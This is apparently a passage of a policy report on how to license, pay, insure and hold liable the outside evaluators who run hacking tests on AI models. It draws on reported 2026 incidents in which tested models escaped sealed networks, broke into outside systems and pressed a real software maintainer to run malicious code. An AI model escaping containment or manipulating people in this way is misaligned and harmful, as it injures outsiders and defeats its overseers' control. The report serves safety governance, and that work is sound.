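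This would remove most of a verifier's liability risk from missing a danger, the risk it can least afford. It wouldn't protect a verifier after a break-in like those of 2026, which presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But it could arguably cover a catastrophe during a test, because the bill counts risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. If a licensed verifier carelessly let a model into a power grid, the owner of the damaged equipment might have no claim against the verifier. The bill's licensing provisions don't require insurance, so they would reduce what verifiers owe without ensuring that verifiers could pay the rest.

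#### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could take payment from a lab if it didn't depend on the result, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. They would not need a licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

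This is surprising because Anthropic had suggested exploring a licensing system only four months earlier, in a policy framework quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on labs' security and containment failures. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and suggested it would address some of the other criticisms in later proposals.

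An injured outsider could at least use a register to find out which evaluators exist and whom to contact, but not whether any of them had checked their networks.

### Would accreditation have caught the open connection?

An inspector might easily have missed it. Suppose an accreditor visited Irregular once a year, at a random time, and some test environments were open to the internet for six months. The visit would fall in that period half the time. If the accreditor then inspected one environment in five, and only one was open, its chance of finding the problem would be:

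50% × 20% = 10%

The number of environments is invented, but the general point holds for any scheme that relies on occasional visits.

Accreditation could have helped more through the procedures it requires. An assessor would probably have asked how Irregular confirmed before each test that a supposedly sealed network was sealed. If Irregular had no good answer, it would have had to introduce a check, which could have caught the problem in January. The rule about agreeing requirements in advance also addresses the "misunderstanding" Anthropic described, because someone at each company would have had to write down whether the test used the internet.

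Accreditation would have helped less with the matching domain name. Irregular already checked its fictional names, so an assessor would have found a procedure in place and might not have noticed that the procedure missed obscure websites.

Experts quoted by Semafor disagreed somewhat about how much existing practices could have helped. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considered keeping a model offline one of the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought evaluators who followed every best practice would probably still need new ones. Mittelsteadt is surely right about the open connection. Fredrikson's point applies better to AISI's test, in which models deliberately given internet access pressed real people to run malicious code, because few existing security standards would have covered that.

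Accrediting evaluators also wouldn't prevent labs' own mistakes. Anthropic wrote the false statement about internet access, and OpenAI ran the test that reached Hugging Face. The Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester called for federal testing standards and containment requirements. These could also cover tests that labs run themselves, which would make them more useful to outsiders than a scheme that covers only contractors.

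### The firm, its staff or the test environment

Companies that hire people to attack their computers have faced a similar choice for years. CREST, a non-profit body founded in Britain, accredits security-testing firms and separately examines individual testers. It assesses firms on things such as operating procedures, staff vetting and protection of clients' data. The Bank of England's scheme for testing major banks relies on CREST-accredited firms, so accreditation can matter a good deal to a firm's business.

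Accreditation gives buyers a quick way to exclude amateurs and a place to complain. It's unclear whether it prevents accidents, because there doesn't seem to be good public evidence comparing accredited firms with others. Exams also have limits. In 2020, notes that seemed to help candidates at one large firm pass CREST exams appeared online, and CREST suspended some exams while it investigated.

Accrediting the firm makes sense for independence, record-keeping and insurance, because the firm signs the contracts and pays the claims. But it is weak evidence about any particular test. Coalfire was already an accredited assessor of cloud services for the US government when its testers went to jail in Iowa, and that accreditation had nothing to do with who could authorize entry to a courthouse.

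Certifying staff would help where a test depends on judgement, such as deciding when a model's odd behaviour should end a run. It would do less to prevent failures caused by a network setting that nobody checked.

Accrediting each test environment would address the 2026 problem most directly, but evaluators change their environments constantly and sometimes have 48 hours to deliver results, so a human inspector couldn't approve every one. It would be more practical for the accreditor to supply an automatic check that tries to reach the internet from inside the environment, and to require evaluators to run it before every test. The accreditor could then inspect the stored results. Anthropic now asks its testers to follow similar practices, but under accreditation an independent body would examine the evidence.

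A sensible scheme would probably combine fairly light accreditation of the firm with this check on the test environment. Tests that deliberately use the internet would need separate approval, since they can't be run on a sealed network.

### Medical devices and the cost of raising standards

After the PIP scandal, the EU quickly raised its standards for the notified bodies that assess medical devices. Several countries and the European Commission began inspecting these bodies jointly. The EU then passed a stricter regulation that required every notified body to apply for designation again.

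Around 80 notified bodies certified medical devices under the old rules in the early 2010s. When the new regulation took full effect in May 2021, only about 20 had the new designation. Some of the others had left the market, and some were still waiting for it.

A long queue followed. In January 2023, the European Commission reported that the 36 notified bodies designated by then had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and the Commission feared shortages of devices, so the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for the rest. By 2025 there were about 50 designated bodies.

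Stricter designation was only one of the causes. The regulation also demanded more clinical evidence and required certification for devices that had not needed it before, and many manufacturers applied late. Some of the certifiers that disappeared may have been poor ones, and removing such certifiers was part of the purpose. It is still unclear how much safer the devices became.

A similar delay would be worse in AI, where labs release new models every few months. If only two accredited evaluators existed and each had a year's backlog, the government would have to hold up releases or let labs skip the test. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by giving the largest labs it covers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Commerce Department first licenses one that has room for a client. But the year would start for all of those labs even if that verifier could take only one of them.

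### A trusted minimum or a few protected firms

The main argument for accreditation is that evaluators may otherwise compete by being undemanding. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in comments on Anthropic's draft that Hashim quotes, expects that without licensing, auditors will offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator that spent two days checking its network would lose work to one that didn't. A required minimum would prevent this and give courts and insurers a standard for judging careless evaluators.

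Even some of the labs' allies see a need for accreditation. When business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They wanted certified auditors who would face legal consequences for negligence. They may partly have wanted to delay mandatory audits, but their complaint about missing standards was fair.

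Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think it can set a minimum standard without fixing today's methods in law. Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, favors licensing competing verifiers and removing those whose work fails in practice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues for judging each lab's safety framework instead of writing technical standards into the statute.

This depends on having enough verifiers to compete and a regulator able to judge them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing too little to establish such a regulator. An understaffed office would probably rely on checking documents, the kind of accreditation least likely to find an open connection.

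Running a scheme also costs money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state government estimated the cost of an earlier version of its auditor register at $5 million to $10 million a year. If ten frontier evaluators had to cover that through fees, each would pay $500,000 to $1 million a year, more than Irregular earned from its first contract with AISI. The California register covers all kinds of AI auditors, so many more firms could share its cost, but a specialised scheme for hacking tests would have few members.

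Firms would have to pay for insurance, security staff and paperwork on top of the fees. Irregular could probably afford this, but a university group or a new non-profit might give up. If only two or three firms were accredited, the problem of 2026 would be repeated on a larger scale, because one firm's mistake could affect every lab's tests. The regulator would also hesitate to remove a firm's licence if nobody else could do its work.

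Public or shared funding could lower these barriers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading labs pay into a common fund for independent assessments. Such a fund could also cover small evaluators' accreditation fees and insurance premiums, and no single lab could then punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing funding. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on barriers to entry, though those reports might come only after smaller evaluators had left the market.

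The case for a minimum standard is strongest for hacking tests run with safeguards off, where a cheap check protects people who never agreed to take part. It is much weaker for an academic who reviews a lab's published results, because that work doesn't risk a break-in to anyone's database. Requiring accreditation only for the dangerous tests would keep most of the benefit for outsiders and leave the rest of the field open to new evaluators.

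## Whether liability makes evaluators test less aggressively

If evaluators have to pay for accidents, they should take more care over their networks. They could also run easier tests, which rarely cause accidents but are less likely to reveal what a model can do. That would leave the public at greater risk from the model itself.

Evaluators have a reason to test less aggressively because they bear much of the cost of an accident but receive little of the benefit of a discovery. An evaluator may have to pay for the damage if its test breaks into a hospital's computers. When a test finds a dangerous ability before release, most of the benefit goes to hospitals that will never learn they were at risk.

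### Three tests of one model

In a hypothetical example, a new model has a dangerous hacking ability. A mild test gives the model a few hours on a small mock network. A moderate test gives it several days and better tools, and an aggressive test adds internet access. If the evaluator finds the ability, the lab strengthens its safeguards and prevents $10 million of harm. An accident during testing costs outsiders $10 million. The evaluator earns the same fee for any test, but finding the ability also brings it $200,000 of new work.

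| Test | Chance of finding the ability | Chance of an accident | Net benefit to society | Evaluator's gain if it never pays for accidents | Evaluator's gain if it always pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 0.1% | $2.99 million | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Moderate | 60% | 1% | $5.9 million | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Aggressive | 65% | 10% | $5.5 million | $130,000 | A loss of $870,000 |

For the moderate test, the calculations are:

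Society's benefit = 60% × $10 million − 1% × $10 million = $5.9 million

Evaluator's gain if it always pays = 60% × $200,000 − 1% × $10 million = $20,000

Society does best with the moderate test here, because the aggressive one finds only slightly more problems and causes ten times as many accidents. An evaluator that never paid for accidents would choose the aggressive test, and one that always paid would choose the mild test. So evaluators can have too little liability as well as too much. If this evaluator paid a fifth of the cost of each accident, it would choose the moderate test.

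A judgment-proof evaluator with only $3 million to lose would also choose the moderate test, but outsiders would bear the other $7 million.

The result depends on how much the evaluator values a discovery. Many people work for evaluators because they worry about AI, and they may care about finding a danger for its own sake. If this evaluator valued a discovery at more than $300,000, it would choose the moderate test even if it paid for every accident.

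The last column also assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, an evaluator would have a reason to take proper care but not to make its tests milder. But no court has decided what proper care means in a hacking test. An evaluator might fear that a judge would consider allowing internet access careless, however well it was monitored. That uncertainty could discourage aggressive testing even if evaluators were liable only for carelessness.

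### Lawsuits, insurers, labs and lost clients

Liability is one reason among others for evaluators to run milder tests, since courts are more likely to make them pay for an accident than for a danger they missed. But no outsider appears to have sued an evaluator over the 2026 tests, so for now the pressure comes from lawsuits that evaluators think might happen.

An insurer could have a more immediate effect by refusing to cover any test that uses the internet. It would pay for an accident but gain nothing if the test found a danger, so it would prefer milder tests for the same reason the evaluator does. This might change if the same insurer also covered the lab's liability after release, because a danger the test missed could then cost the insurer money too.

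Labs can restrict tests directly. A lab needs to know what its model can do, but it may not welcome a result that delays a release. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with deeper access could also leak or misuse information about a model's harmful abilities, or embarrass the lab by publicising worrying behaviour. Some of these risks are serious, but a lab could use them as an excuse to limit an unwelcome test.

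Evaluators may also worry about losing a client or access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that evaluators work under contract to the labs they assess, and that the labs generally set the testing conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form. An evaluator could lose a client by causing an accident or by reporting something the client didn't want to hear, and a limit on its legal liability wouldn't protect it from losing the client in either case.

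Commercial pressure can also favour harder tests, because a lab learns little from a test that every new model passes. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark the company built as models were mastering many established hacking tests. The benchmark uses real systems, such as mobile devices and databases, with their normal defences in place. Irregular doesn't plant weaknesses or tell the model where to look. An evaluator that only wanted to avoid accidents would have little reason to build such a test.

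### What changed after July 2026

Testing became more cautious after the break-ins, at least for a while. Anthropic reported that it stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its search. It soon restarted its internal tests but paused outside tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. By August 31, it had resumed the outside tests under its new conditions for outside testers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

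The pause covered outside cyber tests of unreleased models generally, so other evaluators could have lost work because of a mistake at Irregular. Anthropic didn't say in its August account whether any model missed an outside test as a result.

Irregular's reported decision to cut off all internet access was more drastic. Semafor reported in early August that Irregular would not restore access until it had a new containment process. Irregular doesn't appear to have said publicly since then whether it has restored access.

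These changes are evidence that evaluators and labs become more cautious after an accident, but only weak evidence that liability is the reason. Irregular had reportedly cut off access before anyone filed the first known lawsuit over a rogue AI system, which concerned OpenAI's internal test. It had plenty of other reasons to act, including the risk that it would lose its biggest clients or that its models would hack someone else.

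Evaluators evidently don't need to fear losing a contract to stop a dangerous test. UK AISI, the British government's tester, has no commercial clients to lose, yet it also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. During the pause, it tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most of its work around October 1, about two months after its incident. It took longer than Anthropic, but it had more to redesign because it had deliberately given its models internet access.

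It is also unclear how far Anthropic's conditions make tests milder. Keeping tests offline by default could hide what a model would do with internet access. But the supervised escape attempts Anthropic asks for are themselves fairly aggressive tests, and checking that each task is solvable should make results more accurate.

### Whether a contained test has to be weaker

Irregular argues that some realistic tests need controlled internet access. Without it, evaluators might conclude that a model can't carry out an attack when it only lacked a tool that any criminal could download. OpenAI says AISI allowed access in July partly so that models could find their own tools.

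An evaluator can often give a model what it needs from the internet without connecting the model to it. The evaluator could copy a large collection of software, manuals and public security research into the sealed network before the test. If the model asked for something missing, staff could inspect it, add it and run the test again. This would take more work, and a careless setup could fail. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped through the program meant to give them controlled access to software.

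FrontierCyber suggests another way to make tests realistic, which is to have the model attack a well-defended phone or database that the evaluator owns. Such a target can be just as hard to break into as a stranger's, so the model doesn't necessarily need an open internet connection.

Some attacks are harder to reproduce. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. An evaluator could hire people to play maintainers, but they would know it was an exercise and might respond differently. A model might also recognise a simulated internet and behave differently. This would matter more when testing what the model chooses to do than when testing what it can do.

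Monitoring could also weaken a test by stopping too many runs. Irregular says most existing classifiers flag the legitimate attacks that a hacking test requires. A model whose best runs ended early would appear less capable than it is. The evaluator could reduce this problem by reviewing the stopped runs, restarting those that stayed within the rules, and reporting how many the monitor stopped.

Better containment can even justify a more aggressive test. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example spends $10,000 on monitoring that prevents nine in ten accidents without affecting the results.

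| Test with monitoring | Net benefit to society | Evaluator's gain if it always pays for accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | $2.99 million | $49,000 |
| Moderate | $5.98 million | $100,000 |
| Aggressive | $6.39 million | $20,000 |

The aggressive test is now best for society because it finds the most and rarely causes an accident. The evaluator also moves from the mild test to the moderate one. Liability makes it more careful by giving it a strong reason to buy the monitoring, but its test is still milder than society would want.

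Irregular is probably right that a few tests need the real internet, but that is a weak reason to leave most tests connected. It is also irrelevant to the 2026 break-ins by models that Irregular tested, because Anthropic and OpenAI expected those tests to be offline.

### Security researchers who fear legal action

People who look for flaws in ordinary software have worried about lawsuits for decades, and some evidence suggests that this worry affects their work. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey of 110 researchers. About 49% had feared legal action over their work, and 53% of those, or roughly a quarter of everyone surveyed, had changed or abandoned a project because of it.

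More than 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. They were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree with this as with statements about ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of data or computing power. About 22% had received a legal threat, but only about 2% had been defendants in court.

The survey probably doesn't represent all researchers. Most of the 1,369 people Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited never opened it. Researchers who had a bad experience may have been more willing to answer.

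The same paper describes an experiment in which four researchers asked companies for permission to test their products. Academics got permission in 13 of the 33 cases the team could analyse, but independent researchers got it in only 2 of 20. Three other researchers had agreed to take part but withdrew before the experiment. Two of them feared retaliation from companies they dealt with often, some of which funded their projects. Their fear closely resembles an AI evaluator's fear of upsetting a lab, and it arose without any threat of a lawsuit.

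More recent evidence is mixed. *Under Pressure* (Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, recruited mainly online. About half of the researchers had received a legal threat. Of the researchers and journalists who had received one, 63% did not retract or change their work. But 44% of the whole sample said fear of threats had affected their work, including some who had never received one. That question also covered threats from criminals, so it doesn't measure the effect of lawsuits alone.

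These numbers may be consistent, since someone who has finished a project may defend it against a lawyer's letter but avoid starting another like it. An earlier US government report, quoted in Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*, concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se" but might change how researchers disclosed flaws.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with researchers in the US and UK, some of whom abandoned projects or kept the flaws they found secret because they feared legal trouble. One said that a stranger had offered a large sum for their collection of undisclosed flaws, which they refused to sell. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator that found a dangerous ability and told nobody, which might be worse than not testing at all.

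This evidence applies best to the independent researchers whom safe harbours are meant to protect. The interviewees mentioned contract law more than any other legal risk, largely because companies' terms of service restrict research. A hired evaluator, by contrast, is more likely to fear claims from outsiders. Pisaniello and colleagues also found that researchers who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Liability may therefore deter a firm like Irregular less than the surveys suggest.

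### Auditors who faced fewer lawsuits after 1995

Evidence from accounting suggests almost the opposite. In 1995, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which made it harder for investors to bring class actions against auditors and limited many auditors to paying their own share of the damages. Researchers have since studied whether auditors became less willing to issue going-concern warnings, which tell readers that a company may soon fail.

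*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) summarises a study by Geiger and K. Raghunandan of the last audits of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After the Act, auditors were less likely to have warned that the company might fail. The drop was concentrated among companies with few signs of financial trouble, where auditors had more freedom to decide.

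*Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined 1,871 financially stressed companies, including ones that didn't go bankrupt. Warnings were less common in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and even less common in 1999–2000. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) studied 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. The likelihood of a warning fell most at the six largest audit firms, possibly because they had the most money to lose in a lawsuit and therefore gained the most from the Act.

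These studies are good evidence that auditors' behaviour changed, but weaker evidence of why it changed. The Act applied across the country, so the researchers couldn't compare similar auditors with and without it. They controlled for the companies' size and financial condition, but other things changed too. For example, the American economy grew strongly in the late 1990s, which may have made auditors more optimistic. Fewer warnings aren't always worse, because an auditor afraid of lawsuits might also warn about healthy companies, but that doesn't explain the missing warnings about companies that soon went bankrupt.

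The audit studies and the surveys of security researchers can both be right because the two groups face different legal risks. Security researchers risk a lawsuit by looking for a problem or reporting it, while auditors risk one by failing to report it. For an AI evaluator, liability for accidents is more like the security researcher's risk, and liability for missed dangers would be more like the auditor's. Evaluators currently face more liability for accidents, so the law may give them a stronger reason to avoid accidents than to find dangers.

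This is an argument for holding evaluators responsible for ignoring clear warning signs. It would probably matter most in ambiguous cases, which are common in AI testing. But auditors' reports don't directly show how hard the auditors looked for problems. An evaluator that feared liability for a missed danger might run better tests or just add more warnings to the same report.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

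The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

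The two-year trial covered 473 factories, 233 of which joined the new system, according to 3ie. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
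- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced the chance of such a false report by 80%. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Factory operators presumably realised that the regulator would now see more accurate reports.

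The auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour and that the trial hadn't simply selected better auditors.

Under the old system, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would cost to take the measurements. Some auditors therefore probably skipped measurements and invented the readings, which is an extreme form of lax testing that occurred without any unusual fear of lawsuits.

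Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The trial also doesn't show what happens when auditors' legal liability changes, because it didn't vary liability.

Evidence from pollution audits suggests that an AI evaluator might also do better work if the lab didn't choose it. But random assignment would be harder to use in AI. It would offer little variety, because there are few leading labs and few evaluators able to run advanced hacking tests. A model test is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because the model can behave differently each time. And a more diligent hacking test can endanger outsiders, whereas measuring pollution carefully doesn't endanger anyone else's factory.

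### No direct evidence from AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have measured whether liability makes AI evaluators test less aggressively. Stanford HAI's review of developers' policies didn't measure how legal barriers affected testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how safe harbours would work in practice, including their enforcement, as unresolved. It also notes that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous outside tests, so even a good survey would have very few respondents.

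Evaluators have tended to complain about access rather than liability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests often came too late because they were run on the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident happened earlier in a model's development, so a final test couldn't have prevented it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the complaint is reasonable. It also suggests that some outside tests would remain weak even if evaluators had no liability.

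Evaluators could provide better evidence with fairly little effort. They could publish how many tests they refused or made easier, and whether they did so because of a lawyer, an insurer, a lab or their own concern for outsiders. They could also give the same model the same tasks twice, first with a copy of the internet and then with closely monitored access to the real one. If the scores were similar, Irregular's argument for open access would be much weaker.

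### Remedies for timid testing

#### An indemnity that excludes recklessness

A lab could promise to pay for accidents unless the evaluator was reckless, meaning it knew of a serious danger and ignored it. This protects evaluators more than the usual clinical-trial indemnity, which doesn't cover ordinary negligence either. An evaluator could then run a demanding test without fearing that one honest mistake would bankrupt it.

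In the example with monitoring, suppose the lab pays for every accident as long as the evaluator has bought the monitoring. The evaluator gains $120,000 from the aggressive test, compared with $110,000 from the moderate one and $50,000 from the mild one. It therefore chooses the aggressive test, which is also best for society.

But if the indemnity also covered an evaluator that had skipped the monitoring, the evaluator would save $10,000 by skipping it, raising its gain to $130,000. The expected cost of accidents to outsiders would rise from $100,000 to $1 million. A court might treat a forgotten check as negligent but not reckless, so an indemnity that excludes only recklessness could have this effect. The contract should list a few essential checks, such as confirming that the network is sealed, and withhold the indemnity if the evaluator skips them.

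The indemnity also gives the lab a reason to want milder tests, since the lab now pays for accidents. The lab's liability for harm after release should give it a reason to want more aggressive tests, but only a weak one, because such harm is hard to trace. Some labs might therefore restrict tests too much to limit what they pay under the indemnity.

#### Payment that doesn't depend on the result

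OpenAI already says that its payments to outside assessors don't depend on what they find. This is worth requiring of every lab, but it only partly removes the pressure on evaluators, who can still worry about whether the lab will hire them again. The more important part of the Gujarat reform was probably that factories couldn't choose or dismiss their auditors, though the trial can't confirm this.

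A common fund of the kind already proposed for independent assessments could choose and pay evaluators instead. It should pay enough to cover containment, or evaluators would have to choose between safe tests and thorough ones. A flat fee alone gives an evaluator little reason to work hard, because a mild test earns as much as an aggressive one. The fund could ask a second evaluator to repeat a small, random part of each test and offer more work to evaluators whose results were confirmed. It shouldn't pay a bonus for every dangerous ability found, since that would encourage exaggeration.

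Labs would still control access to their models, so the fund would need a contractual or legal right to use them.

#### A minimum level of testing

A regulator or accreditor could set a minimum intensity for tests, for example by specifying the number of runs, how long each must last, which safeguards the lab must switch off and what tools the model must have. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits could be a starting point, with a higher level for the most capable models. They would need adapting, because they don't set the details of a hacking test.

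The minimum would have to bind labs too. An evaluator can't run a five-day test in 48 hours or study abilities that the lab's safeguards hide. If the lab won't provide enough time or access, the evaluator should be able to refuse to certify that the testing met the minimum.

A fixed minimum could also become the most that anyone does, or go out of date as models learn to pass old tests. The regulator could review the minimum every few months and require some tasks to be new. It would also need to set a minimum standard of containment, because requiring harder tests without one would put more outsiders at risk. A mandatory test also makes the case for an indemnity from the lab much stronger, because it would be unfair to make an evaluator run a dangerous test and then pay for an accident that it had taken every required step to prevent.

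A strict minimum may be too rigid for tests that need internet access, because evaluators should be free to refuse a test they can't contain properly. If they refuse, they could be required to state in their report that the model worked offline, how internet access might have helped it, and who decided against allowing it. Readers would then know that a reassuring result isn't evidence of what an attacker with a normal connection could do.
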